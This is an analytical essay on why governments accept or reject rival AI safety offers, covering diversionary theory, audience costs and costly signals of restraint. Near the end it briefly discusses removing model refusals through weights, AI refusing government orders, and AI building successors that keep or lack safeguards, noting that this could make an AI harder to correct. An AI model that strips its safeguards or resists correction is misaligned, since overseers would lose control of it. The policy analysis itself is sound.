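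Beijing also agreed to help with a United Nations resolution on Iran, on the condition that its help stay private. This is very close to the choice in the example, where the leader will cooperate for a cost of 1 but not for a cost of 5. (Secrecy had its limits even then. Huntsman's prediction is public because WikiLeaks published the cable.)

Carter's statistics show that disputes tended to come when the market fell, but not why. Investors may sell shares because they see a dispute coming, so the dispute would be causing the fall. She controlled for economic conditions, political meetings and recent conflict, which makes other explanations less likely but doesn't rule this one out. A market slump might also make leaders feel vulnerable and respond more sharply to real provocations. Her data end before Xi Jinping took power, so her prediction that he would use diversion more than his predecessors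 is an extrapolation.

The private messages are better evidence of motive than the statistics, but they didn't commit China to anything, and an ambitious government would also have wanted to calm the ambassador. Carter treats the South China Sea episode as saber-rattling that had no lasting effect. Yet China began building artificial islands there within four years, so the presentation in March 2010 may have been more serious than Huntsman thought.

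### When trouble at home leads to compromise

China's handling of its border disputes seems to contradict the idea that governments quarrel with foreigners to divert attention from problems at home. China settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often with substantial concessions (Fravel 2005, *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*). It tended to compromise when the regime was in trouble, for instance after the revolt in Tibet and the Tiananmen protests.

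Fravel thinks that Chinese leaders rarely need a foreign conflict to distract from trouble at home, because they have censorship, surveillance and the police. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialize China rapidly, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Between 1960 and 1963, China settled borders with six states and offered India a swap of territorial claims. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Deng Xiaoping called for calm in foreign affairs, and China repaired relations with Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam over the next few years. When the Shanghai index fell by almost 45 percent in 2015 and early 2016, China did not start a violent crisis. When protests broke out against Covid restrictions in November 2022, the police traced demonstrators through their phones, and the protests ended within days.

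He does think domestic trouble can make China more dangerous, but for a different reason. Chinese leaders remember how foreign powers took advantage of the collapsing Qing dynasty, and when they feel weak they watch for others trying to do the same. In 1962, while still suffering from famine, China attacked Indian positions on the disputed border. A senior Chinese general explained that India had moved forward because it thought China was weak and easy to bully. In 2012, Japan bought three disputed islands while the Communist Party was preparing a difficult change of leadership. Beijing suspected that the timing was deliberate and responded with sea patrols and a freeze on high-level relations that lasted several years.

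Unlike a stock index, case histories like these can show what leaders said and the order of events. But they are few, and historians can dispute the motives in each. Fravel himself mentions that some scholars see China's 1969 ambush of Soviet troops as Mao's attempt to unite the party. His cases are also mostly wars and border settlements with neighbors. A government might give up land to Laos while making angry speeches about the United States, so he and Carter could both be right about much of what they studied.

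Carter and Fravel would expect different things of a Chinese government that rejects an AI offer during an economic slump. On Carter's account, Chinese officials don't really think the offer is a threat, and they should be noticeably friendlier in private. On Fravel's account, they suspect that Washington timed the offer to exploit their weakness, so they would probably be just as suspicious in private. Added American pressure would make matters worse in either case. Carter fears that it would push a posturing leader into policies he had only pretended to want, while Fravel fears that it would confirm the officials' suspicion.

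### Does an unhappy public want a fight?

Diversionary theory often assumes that people unhappy with their lives will welcome a tougher foreign policy. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* (Alkon and Logan, 2025) tested this in a survey that showed Chinese nationals multimedia material about two sources of discontent, the coronavirus and an economic slowdown. The material had strong direct effects, so respondents evidently paid attention to it. But domestic conditions made no difference to the foreign policies they preferred, across hundreds of ways of analyzing the data and dividing up the respondents.

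An experiment can isolate the effect of a reminder of bad news, but it can't reproduce the experience of losing a job. This one also measured only what the public wants, and a leader might still start a quarrel in the mistaken belief that it will help him. The result is fairly compatible with Carter's version of the theory, which doesn't assume that public discontent creates a demand for toughness, only that the elite is unhappy and the public already likes toughness. But it does count against the more common claim that hard times make the Chinese people want confrontation and their leaders then supply it.

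### How a hardliner can spoil an offer

People with no power to accept or reject an offer can still wreck it. Baliga and Sjöström use game theory in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* to explain how a hardliner can provoke a conflict between two leaders just by making a public statement, even when everyone knows that is his aim.

In their model, two leaders each choose a hawkish or a dovish action without knowing what the other will do. If both are dovish, each gets 0. A leader who is dovish while the other is hawkish loses an amount *d*. A hawkish leader pays a cost *c*, which only he knows, and gains *μ* if the other turns out to be dovish. If *p* is the chance that the other leader will be hawkish, the net benefit of choosing the hawkish action is

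*μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*.

Suppose *d* is 4, *μ* is 2 and this leader's cost is 3. The benefit is then 2*p* − 1, so he will be dovish as long as he thinks the other leader is less than 50 percent likely to be hawkish. He is a moderate who would like peace but is afraid of being dovish when the other leader is hawkish.

The situation changes if a hardliner in the leader's country wants him to be hawkish and knows his cost. The hardliner makes a provocative statement only when the leader is a moderate who would otherwise choose peace but could be frightened out of it. The foreign leader hears the statement, expects the moderate to turn hawkish out of fear, and very probably turns hawkish himself. The moderate expects this and turns hawkish too. The hardliner has changed the foreign leader's intentions without revealing anything about them.

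The hardliner's silence also does harm. If he says nothing, the foreign leader can infer that the opposing leader isn't a nervous moderate. That rules out some of the leaders who would have chosen peace, so the foreign leader becomes more wary than if the hardliner had never existed. Both leaders would be better off without the hardliner, even a leader who shares his views, because hawks also prefer a dovish opponent.

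A private warning to his own leader wouldn't work for the hardliner, because he influences that leader only by alarming the foreign one. He therefore needs publicity for much the same reason that the leader with the encirclement narrative needs secrecy. Leaking news of a quiet AI agreement could raise the latter leader's loss from 1 to 5 and kill the deal.

All this depends on *d* being larger than *μ*, so that fear makes leaders more hawkish. If *μ* is larger, a moderate who expects a hawkish opponent backs down, and the hardliner's provocations stop working. AI could fit either case. A hardliner can provoke a government that mainly fears stopping while its rival races ahead. A government that thinks a race between two reckless countries would be worse than falling behind might respond to a frightening rival with more restraint.

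The model shows that this kind of manipulation is possible, but not that it is common. Baliga and Sjöström cite Ariel Sharon's September 2000 visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as a real example. The visit helped set off the second Palestinian uprising and derail the peace process. A real hardliner may understand his leader's thinking less well than the hardliner in the model does. If he misjudges it, he may alarm the foreign leader while his own leader stays dovish.

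### Mao and "peaceful evolution"

John Foster Dulles, who saw Soviet troop cuts as a sign of weakness, got a similar reception when he talked about peace. In January 1959 he told the New York State Bar Association that law and justice should replace force between nations. That November Mao handed out this and two other Dulles speeches at a small meeting of senior officials in Hangzhou. Dulles had said that giving up force did not mean keeping things as they were, and that there would be peaceful change. According to Bo Yibo's *Memoirs* (1991), Mao asked, "Change whom peacefully?", to laughter. He told the meeting that the United States wanted to keep its own order and corrupt China's system from within, which he called "peaceful evolution."

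Mao had reason to see a hostile aim behind Dulles's call for law. Three days before the New York speech, Dulles had told Congress that the United States hoped to encourage changes within the Soviet world, by which he meant all the socialist countries. The United States was also still enforcing an embargo on China. But Mao treated the call for law as only a disguise for that aim, which left Dulles no way to sound sincere.

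The timing suggests that domestic politics mattered too. Bo, a former finance minister, writes that Mao had paid close attention to similar remarks by Dulles in 1953 but didn't raise the issue then, when the economy was growing and the country was stable. By late 1959 Mao had fallen out with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and his own defense minister, Peng Dehuai, had criticized the Great Leap Forward. Mao believed, wrongly according to Bo, that Peng's criticism was part of a combined attack by enemies inside and outside the country. The idea of a foreign plot made it easier to treat an honest critic as a traitor, and in 1960 Mao told a visiting Danish communist that Peng led a group of revisionists.

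Mao began with a small closed meeting, so he probably wasn't trying only to impress the public. He may have been trying to impress the other leaders, who were best placed to remove him, or he may have believed what he told them. Bo's account also needs some caution, because he published it two years after Tiananmen, when the party again had good reason to warn about Western subversion.

The meeting took place months before China began settling its borders with its neighbors. Mao's government was conciliatory toward several countries during the famine, but not toward the United States. A government in trouble may therefore compromise with many countries and still refuse an offer from the one rival it blames for the trouble.

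### Khamenei and the velvet glove

In March 2009 Barack Obama recorded *The President's Message to the Iranian People* (2009), a White House video for Nowruz, the Iranian new year. He acknowledged decades of strain, promised honest and respectful diplomacy and spoke directly to Iran's leaders. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had the final say in Iranian politics, replied the next day before a chanting crowd in Mashhad. American government translators titled his speech *Iranian Supreme Leader Demands 'Real' Change from US* (2009). Khamenei said the extended hand was no good if it was an iron hand in a velvet glove, and that a government that changed its tactics but kept its aims was practicing deceit.

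Much of the speech was a list of grievances, and several were real. The United States had helped Iraq in its war against Iran, and in 1988 an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Khamenei asked whether Washington had lifted its sanctions or released Iranian assets, and complained that the message offering friendship also accused Iran of supporting terrorism. He ended with a conditional offer, "You change, and we shall change as well." In comments published by the National Democratic Institute, an analyst at the Century Foundation thought the speech showed that Iran could be open to a friendlier relationship. Although the crowd shouted "Death to America" during the speech, that is a reasonable reading of Khamenei's words.

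In June 2009, mass protests broke out over the reelection of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and the government arrested thousands of people. By November, Khamenei was warning that wise officials would never be "deceived by a smile." The following March, he denounced American criticism of the crackdown and asked whether the friendly hand was really a hostile one in disguise, Gulf News reported. Obama's explanation, in a later Nowruz message, was that Iran's leaders had "sought their own legitimacy through hostility to America," according to Iran Times.

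The protests gave Khamenei a strong new reason to find a foreign enemy. They also gave him a new reason to fear one, since the United States was now openly criticizing how he treated his opponents. We can't tell these motives apart from his public speeches alone. Evidence of what he said in private might help, as might his response to a real concession, such as the release of the assets he had mentioned.

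### Americans who gain from a Chinese threat

American politicians can profit from hostility too. In *Diversionary cheap talk*, Carter (2020) applied her approach to the United States, using a record of 50,000 American foreign policy events built from *New York Times* articles. She found that presidents criticize other countries more when unemployment and inflation rise. They tend to pick historical rivals, and Democratic presidents do it most. Attia's *Divert when it does not hurt* found that presidents were also more likely to impose sanctions when unemployment was high.

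However, *Presidents and the Rhetoric of Recessions* reports no sign that presidents talk more about foreign policy in a recession. The two findings on rhetoric are compatible, since a president could mention other countries just as often but more harshly. As with the Shanghai index, none of these patterns shows what a particular president was thinking.

A hawkish position may help an American candidate even if voters disagree with it. *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy* (Friedman 2022) argues, partly from a survey experiment, that presidents and candidates can use such positions to look like strong leaders, which gives them a reason to be more hawkish than voters want. So even if a poll showed that most Americans favor AI safety talks with China, a senator who also favored the talks could still gain by attacking them.

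An American president would also find it harder to take the private route than a Chinese leader, who controls the press and doesn't have to answer questions from an opposition party. But the Chinese leader still depends on Washington to keep a deal secret, and he may refuse one he would otherwise want if he expects the Americans to leak it.

AI companies have their own reasons to stress a Chinese threat. Export controls that slow Chinese developers could benefit the companies that compete with them, and any American developer might hope that fear of losing to China will persuade Congress to regulate lightly. A chipmaker like Nvidia has a reason to oppose the controls, since it loses customers when Washington tightens them. A company's warning can still be true when the company stands to gain from it. Anthropic would gain from the tighter chip controls it has called for, and it may also be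 right that they would make the world safer.

We can judge these warnings as we judge Beijing's, by whether they change when the offer does. A senator who says that talks would let China steal American technology should be less worried about talks limited to an emergency phone line. If the senator attacks those just as fiercely, political gain becomes the more likely explanation. A company that wants to slow China down for safety's sake should be willing to relax the controls in return for Chinese safeguards that outsiders can check. If it would oppose that trade, it has another reason for supporting the controls, which might be profit or a danger that safeguards wouldn't address, such as China's military use of AI.

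## How do audience costs limit what a leader can offer or accept?

A leader who has publicly called a rival's AI safety proposal a trap will find it embarrassing to sign it. Political scientists call the penalty for such a reversal an audience cost. They developed the idea to explain threats of war, and it needs some adjustment to fit offers of cooperation.

In October 1962 President Kennedy went on television to demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Making the demand publicly rather than privately made it harder for him to back down, which should have given Soviet leaders a reason to take him seriously. Fearon (1994) modeled this in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In the model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. The longer the confrontation lasts, the more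 a leader loses by backing down, so a leader who isn't willing to fight should want to quit early. Each side therefore learns about the other's willingness to fight from how long it stays in.

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that audience costs can also create a will to fight that wasn't there before. After enough speeches, a leader may prefer war to the humiliation of retreat. If both leaders reach that point before either notices, they can end up fighting over something neither had thought worth a war.

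Fearon distinguished audience costs from the loss caused by the concession itself. A leader who gives up an island loses it whether he does so on the first or last day of a crisis. The audience cost is the additional loss he suffers because he had sworn to defend it.

### When the cost falls on accepting

Leaders in Fearon's model get into trouble when they back down from a threat, but backing down from an accusation can be just as awkward. Suppose again that cooperation on AI safety is worth 3 units to a leader, and that each speech in which he calls the proposal containment adds 1 unit to the political damage he would suffer by accepting it. He would still accept after two speeches but refuse after four, even though neither the proposal nor his opinion of it has changed. A government takes this risk when it announces its proposal before sounding out the rival, because the announcement invites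 a public answer that is hard to take back.

Public statements can constrain American leaders in the same way. A president who has told voters that any limit on AI would let China win the race will have to justify the reversal if he later agrees to one.

Once a leader has signed an agreement, audience costs start to help. If he has publicly promised to keep to a limit, breaking it will hurt him politically, so the rival has some reason to believe him. Scholars call this tying hands, and it is one of several ways to make an offer believable. But audience costs also hold a leader to a public promise never to cooperate.

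How a leader can win support for the deal also depends on why people would object to it. Some may think it is bad for the country, and better terms could win them over. Others may mind only that the leader has contradicted himself. For them, he needs an excuse, such as new evidence that AI is dangerous or a change in what the other side is offering.

### Who can punish a dictator?

Fearon expected democracies to be better at using audience costs because their leaders can lose elections, a risk Xi Jinping does not face. The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that most autocrats also have an audience, the senior officials who could remove them.

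An official who moves against the leader alone may go to prison, so each official will act only if he expects enough others to join him. Weeks thinks officials can act together if the leader doesn't personally control the secret police and if they can expect to keep their jobs after he falls. The men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the KGB's support, and nearly all the top officials stayed in office afterward. Officials in Kim Il Sung's North Korea had no such hope. Kim once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and he gave many powerful posts to relatives.

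Weeks tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She estimated that targets responded with military action to about 27 percent of threats from democracies and to a similar share of threats from single-party states. The figure was 48 percent for threats from personalist rulers, who personally control appointments and the police. This is indirect evidence, because a target may resist for reasons unrelated to the other side's domestic politics. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates audience costs country by country, finds that a free press and a history of rivalry matter as well as regime type.

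China is a single-party state, but Xi has abolished the presidential term limit and removed many senior generals, which brings the country closer to personalist rule. On Weeks's account, that should make it easier for him to accept a proposal his own media have denounced. It should also make his public promises less convincing abroad, because fewer people could punish him for breaking them.

### What Chinese citizens hold against their government

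Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults to see whether citizens who can't vote a leader out still think less of him for making an empty threat. In 2014 they asked 3,261 of them to imagine that one foreign country had invaded another. Some respondents read that China stayed out, and others that China threatened to intervene and then did nothing. According to Li's 2018 preprint, disapproval of the government was 12 points higher among those who read about the empty threat. An earlier American experiment with the same scenario found a 16-point difference.

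The two publics differed more when the government went beyond words. If soldiers died before the government backed down, disapproval rose by 32 points in the United States but only 13 in China. If China used force without losing anyone and then backed down, disapproval there rose by about 7 points, less than after a purely verbal threat. Chinese respondents seem to have given their government some credit for showing strength.

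In 2015 the other 2,114 respondents read about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. This is closer to an AI agreement, because China was promising to help rather than threatening to fight. Disapproval was 7 points higher when China promised troops and didn't send them than when it never joined, and 10 points higher when it sent them and then pulled out midway. About 60 percent of those who disapproved of the broken promise said it would damage China's reputation. So a Chinese government that publicly promised to limit AI would probably face some public disapproval for breaking its word, as long as people found out, which censors could make difficult.

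Communist Party members penalized the government less for empty threats than other people did, by about 6 points compared with 11. This counts slightly against the idea that regime insiders are the ones who punish leaders. But the party has roughly 100 million members, and hardly any of them have a say in who leads it.

How much the public disapproves of a leader who backs down also depends on how specific his threat was. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't act on. Tønnesson (2023), in *When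 and How China De-escalates in Crises*, sees a similar pattern in China's behavior over three decades. China tends to back down when it risks a major conflict, and to talk tough while doing so.

By this standard, Yuyuan Tantian's attack on Anthropic in August 2026 committed Beijing to very little, because it set terms for talks rather than ruling them out.

Weiss and Dafoe also found that the government could win approval for restraint by saying that patience now would bring success later. Approval rose too when the government recalled injustices China had suffered from foreign powers. An encirclement narrative may therefore help compromise as well as hinder it, since a leader who publicly complains about foreign bullying may find it easier to give way quietly on something else.

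*Can China Back Down?*, by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2017), describes a 2015 experiment on concessions in a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. A Chinese leader who backed down got more approval if he turned to economic sanctions instead of force, or if he accepted United Nations mediation. He also got more approval if he said that China was a peaceful nation, or that a conflict would hurt its development. But if he backed down in the face of American military threats, his approval was lower than if he had given no justification, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks.

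An American official who tries to frighten China into accepting AI limits may therefore increase the public disapproval Beijing would face for accepting them. It's less clear whether threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies would do the same, because the experiment tested only military threats. None of these experiments had a government denounce a foreign proposal and then sign it, so they can only suggest how the Chinese public would react if Beijing did that with an AI proposal.

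### Does the other side notice?

Audience costs can't influence a rival who doesn't know about them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to imagine that a foreign country wanted the United States to leave a military base next door to it. Some read that the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that he made no threat. The share who thought his own people approved of him was 28.6 percentage points lower among those who read about the empty threat. Whether he was a dictator or the head of an elected government made no significant difference.

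Americans may even overestimate these costs. In Li and Chen's survey, an empty threat lowered approval of the Chinese government by only about 4 points, because most of the people who turned against it would otherwise have been neutral. The scenarios were too different for an exact comparison, but Americans might readily believe a Chinese negotiator who says that the public would never let him sign.

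Officials may pay less attention to a leader's predicament than survey respondents who have just read a few paragraphs about it. Takei and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that Khrushchev gave little serious thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban Missile Crisis, although Kennedy's speech is a standard example of an audience cost.

According to Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Chinese leaders can make conceding to a foreign country visibly dangerous for themselves by allowing protests against it. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that a wave of online nationalism in 2012 helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea.

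But stirring up public opinion can backfire. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, experts from the region thought China was less likely to back down after it had done so, but the policies they then favored generally went against China's interests. Chinese public anger at American AI companies might similarly persuade Washington that Beijing can't compromise and that there is no point in making it an offer.

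### Do leaders really pay?

People in a survey have little to consider except whether the leader kept his word, but in real crises they have much more to weigh. Snyder and Borghard found hardly any sign of audience costs when they reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez and the Iran hostage crisis. Leaders usually avoided threats that would bind them. Eisenhower and Dulles, for example, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing," which left them free to do almost anything.

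Snyder and Borghard also think the public cares more about a policy's results than about consistency. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where audience costs played a part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions. As his critic Branislav Slantchev summarizes them, democratic leaders prefer not to commit themselves publicly, opponents ignore the commitments they do make, and other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev objects that the theory doesn't claim democracies are better at generating audience costs. That may be true of the model itself, but Fearon did draw that conclusion from it.

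A more serious problem is that leaders who fear audience costs will try to avoid them, so historians would find few examples of leaders incurring them, however strong the fear was. *Going Private*, which covers crises from 1946 to 1994, finds that when American security interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about an adversary unless they were quite confident of winning a fight. That fits the critics' claim that leaders like to stay flexible, but it also fits the idea that they stay quiet because audience costs are real. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu (2012) share the critics' doubts about the theory but argue that case histories are a poor way to detect such costs.

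If the critics are right, a leader can accept an AI offer that he once denounced, provided the public likes the result. But a public that has heard for years that American safety proposals are a form of containment may not like it. The leader would then lose support over the deal itself rather than over contradicting himself, although his own speeches helped to make the deal unpopular. An excuse for changing his mind would do little to win that support back.

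### Who can best make an offer?

Richard Nixon built his career on anticommunism and then went to China in 1972. According to an old saying, only Nixon could have done it, because voters would have suspected a softer president of giving too much away.

Suppose there are 100 possible agreements with a rival, half of them good for the country, and voters can't tell which are good but leaders can. A dove, who likes cooperation for its own sake, would sign 45 of the good agreements and 30 of the bad ones. A hawk would sign 30 of the good ones and only 5 of the bad. Voters who see a dove sign an agreement should therefore be 60 percent sure that it is good, compared with 86 percent if a hawk signs. But the hawk passes up 20 good agreements.

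*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found in survey experiments that hawks have an advantage at home when they pursue reconciliation. Voters had more confidence in a reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see that hawk as a moderate. The advantage persisted even when the effort failed.

Foreigners, by contrast, are more suspicious of hawks than of doves. In 2021 the same two researchers told American respondents that a future Russian president had closed one of his military bases in the Arctic, and asked whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States was the stronger power in the region, about 30 percent said yes if the Russian president was a hawk and about 46 percent if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger and would remain so, only 17 percent said yes if he was a hawk, and barely more if he was a dove. Respondents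 in that second scenario were still much more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace, but they didn't want their country to stay behind. If Chinese citizens think the same way, even a sincere American president may struggle to persuade them to accept an AI limit that would keep China in second place.

*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models an election in which voters choose between a hawkish and a dovish party after seeing how a rival responds to the government. In the model, when trust is low but continued conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to start cooperating is a moderate from the hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the rival to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. Presumably that is partly because the hawk's own party is less inclined to abandon the agreement later.

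All this assumes that leaders answer to voters. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that the hawk's advantage largely disappears in autocracies. A dictator doesn't need to convince a poorly informed public, and the officials he does need to convince know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. An autocratic dove can therefore follow his own preferences. The best combination would be a hawk in the democracy and a dove in the autocracy, as when Ronald Reagan dealt with Mikhail Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin made peace with Egypt's Anwar Sadat.

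Both of Goldfien's cases paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, and both succeeded, so they can't show how often other pairings would have worked. Mao Zedong was hardly a dove when he received Nixon, but he had a strong reason to want American help because Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border three years earlier. A shared danger may matter more than either leader's temperament, and a serious enough AI accident could conceivably give rivals a similar reason to cooperate.

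### What secrecy gains and loses

A leader can avoid most audience costs by accepting an offer privately, as Carter thinks Chinese leaders have often done, but a private promise is also easier to break.

The leader in the earlier example would gain 3 units from cooperating, but lose 5 if he did it publicly and only 1 if he did it privately. Suppose that after benefiting from cooperation, he could gain another 2 by breaking the agreement, but his own public would punish him with a loss of 4 if he had promised publicly. That penalty would make him keep a public promise, but he won't make one because cooperating publicly would leave him 2 worse off. He would make a private promise, since cooperating privately leaves him 2 better off, but he would then break it because his public wouldn't punish him.

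The rival has one way to hold him to the deal, which is to threaten to reveal it. Revealing it would raise the cost of his cooperation from 1 to 5, and the extra 4 is more than he would gain by cheating. But the threat is less useful if the rival has also hidden the deal from its own public, or if the leader's state media can persuade people that the story is a lie.

The Cuban missile crisis ended with a partly secret bargain. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed within a few months. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his own missiles, then tried to get the promise about Turkey confirmed in writing. Robert Kennedy returned the letter because he feared it might one day become public. The United States did remove the missiles, and the Soviets could see that for themselves.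 A secret promise to hold back an AI model would be much harder to check.

The secrecy protected Kennedy, but it hurt Khrushchev, who appeared to have retreated for very little. His colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him two years later. So the receiver of an offer sometimes needs the deal to be public, so that he can show people at home what he got in return.

Governments can also negotiate in secret and then announce the result. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, flew to Beijing secretly in July 1971, and Nixon announced his own visit only after the Chinese had agreed to it. Neither side had to defend a proposal that might have failed, and after the announcement both would have been embarrassed to cancel.

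## What makes an offer of restraint believable?

A leader who is free to accept a rival's offer of restraint still has to decide whether the rival is sincere. Whether any costly signal can settle that question depends on how much sincere and insincere rivals would each gain from being trusted.

Suppose a government proposes limits on AI and wants its rival to believe it will keep to them. If the government is sincere, the rival's trust is worth 10 units to it, because it expects years of cooperation. If it plans to exploit the rival, trust is worth only 6, because the cooperation will end when it cheats. A gesture that meant giving up 8 units would leave the sincere government 2 units better off and the exploiter 2 worse off, so only the sincere one would make it. Any other sacrifice between 6 and 10 would work too. If the gesture meant giving up only 5, both would make it, and the rival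 couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Now suppose the exploiter values trust at 50, because trust would keep its rival quiet until the exploiter had built an AI system powerful enough to dominate that rival. The exploiter will sacrifice up to 50 to be trusted, while the sincere government still won't sacrifice more than 10. An exploiter would therefore copy any gesture that a sincere government was willing to make. A gesture that required a sacrifice of 30 would even be a bad sign, because only an exploiter would give up that much.

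### Cooperating on something smaller first

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states are. In the version of his model that Yoder and Haynes tested, two states cooperate on a smaller matter, where either could cheat the other, before moving on to a larger one.

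Yoder and Haynes turned the model into a game that students played for money. In the main round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a partner who cooperated, 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who cheated. A hostile player instead earned $1 for cheating a partner who cooperated and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. If this were the only round, a benign player should cooperate only if the partner is at least 50 percent likely to be benign.

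An earlier round, usually for smaller stakes, can show whether a player is benign or hostile. A hostile player could cheat immediately, or cooperate at first to cheat a trusting partner later. If the early stakes are tiny, hostile players do better by waiting, so they cooperate too, and cooperation is little evidence that a player is benign. If the early stakes are huge, benign players are afraid to cooperate. Somewhere in between, benign players cooperate and hostile ones cheat immediately, so each player learns which type the other is.

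That range can be calculated from the payoffs. If each player thinks the other is 80 percent likely to be hostile, the early round has to be worth between 40 and 67 percent of the main one. At 90 percent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd is therefore right that suitable stakes exist even when distrust is very deep, but no government can measure the stakes of an AI agreement precisely enough to hit such a narrow range. Offensive realists call this the Goldilocks problem. They think real opportunities will nearly always be too small to prove anything or too dangerous to risk.

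The experiment had 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, and the early round worked roughly as Kydd expected. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the early stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating after intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less than the model predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen payoffs and odds that favored cooperation. When players knew the other player had only a one in three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the main round, even after intermediate stakes.

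Diplomats have more experience and more time to think than students playing for a dollar. But the students knew the exact payoffs and the odds of meeting a hostile partner, and no one can give a government those numbers.

### When the exploiter has more to gain

Several American companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. If the United States built such AI well before anyone else, it might gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say it is far from clear that AI could provide this. But a rival that feared this outcome might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They ask how the United States could convince other countries in advance that it would not "trample" them, meaning use such power to threaten their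 survival.

Patell and Guest argue that helping its adversaries in this way would also serve Washington's own interests, because a war with a major power would do the United States severe harm even if it won.

A decisive advantage creates two difficulties for a government trying to prove its restraint. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and how the United States behaves while rivals can still retaliate is weak evidence of how it would behave once those rivals couldn't. The second is the type shift problem. The president who makes a promise will eventually leave office, and may want different things after gaining so much power.

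Suppose a nervous rival would lose 20 units by attacking first and 100 by being trampled. It should hold off only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 20 percent. If it sees a 30 percent chance that a later president will turn aggressive and that nothing will stop him, it should attack, even if it is certain that the current president is sincere.

Patell and Guest then describe four kinds of costly signal, taken from the political scientist Kai Quek. The first is tying hands, for example by making a public promise that would be costly to break. The second is a sunk cost, which a government pays immediately, whatever it does afterward. The third is an installment cost, which the government also has to pay whatever it does, but later, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. The fourth is a reducible cost, which the government pays now and can later recover. Quek's example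 is bomb shelters, which repay some of their cost if there is a war. A government that wanted to signal restraint could instead hand over a deposit and get it back by keeping its promise.

These costs have very different effects on an exploiter who stands to gain 50:

| Kind of cost | A sincere sender pays | An exploiter pays | What would stop the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Nothing | A penalty for breaking its word | A penalty of at least 50 |
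| Sunk | The full cost now | The full cost now | Nothing a sincere sender would pay |
| Installment | The full cost later | The full cost later | Nothing a sincere sender would pay |
| Reducible | A deposit, later returned | A deposit, later lost | A deposit of at least 50 |

Sunk and installment costs fail because sincere senders and exploiters bear them equally, and exploiters have more to gain. The other two work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough that neither kind of sender would gain by breaking it. The rival then doesn't need to know whether the sender is sincere. Accepting the penalty wouldn't reveal that anyway, because an exploiter would also accept it if the alternative were being attacked, even though it would have to give up exploiting the rival.

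A penalty that large is hard to find. Audience costs probably wouldn't be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so made the country stronger. Foreign governments might want to punish the president but be unable to.

A more radical approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make trampling impossible. The United States would build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even on the government's orders. But developers don't know how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret models existed. Even a well-behaved AI might invent something that people could use to trample others, or help build a successor without the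 guarantee.

Developers could try to build each system so that it would help create only successors with the same guarantee. That might reassure Beijing, but it would also make the AI harder to correct if its goals turned out to be wrong.

### What Washington could offer

Patell and Guest propose several steps that the United States could begin soon. It could require developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, and to change that part only through a public process. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint. Regular diplomacy would not prove good intentions, since a state with hostile aims could offer the same assurances, but it would help a rival notice whether American aims were changing.

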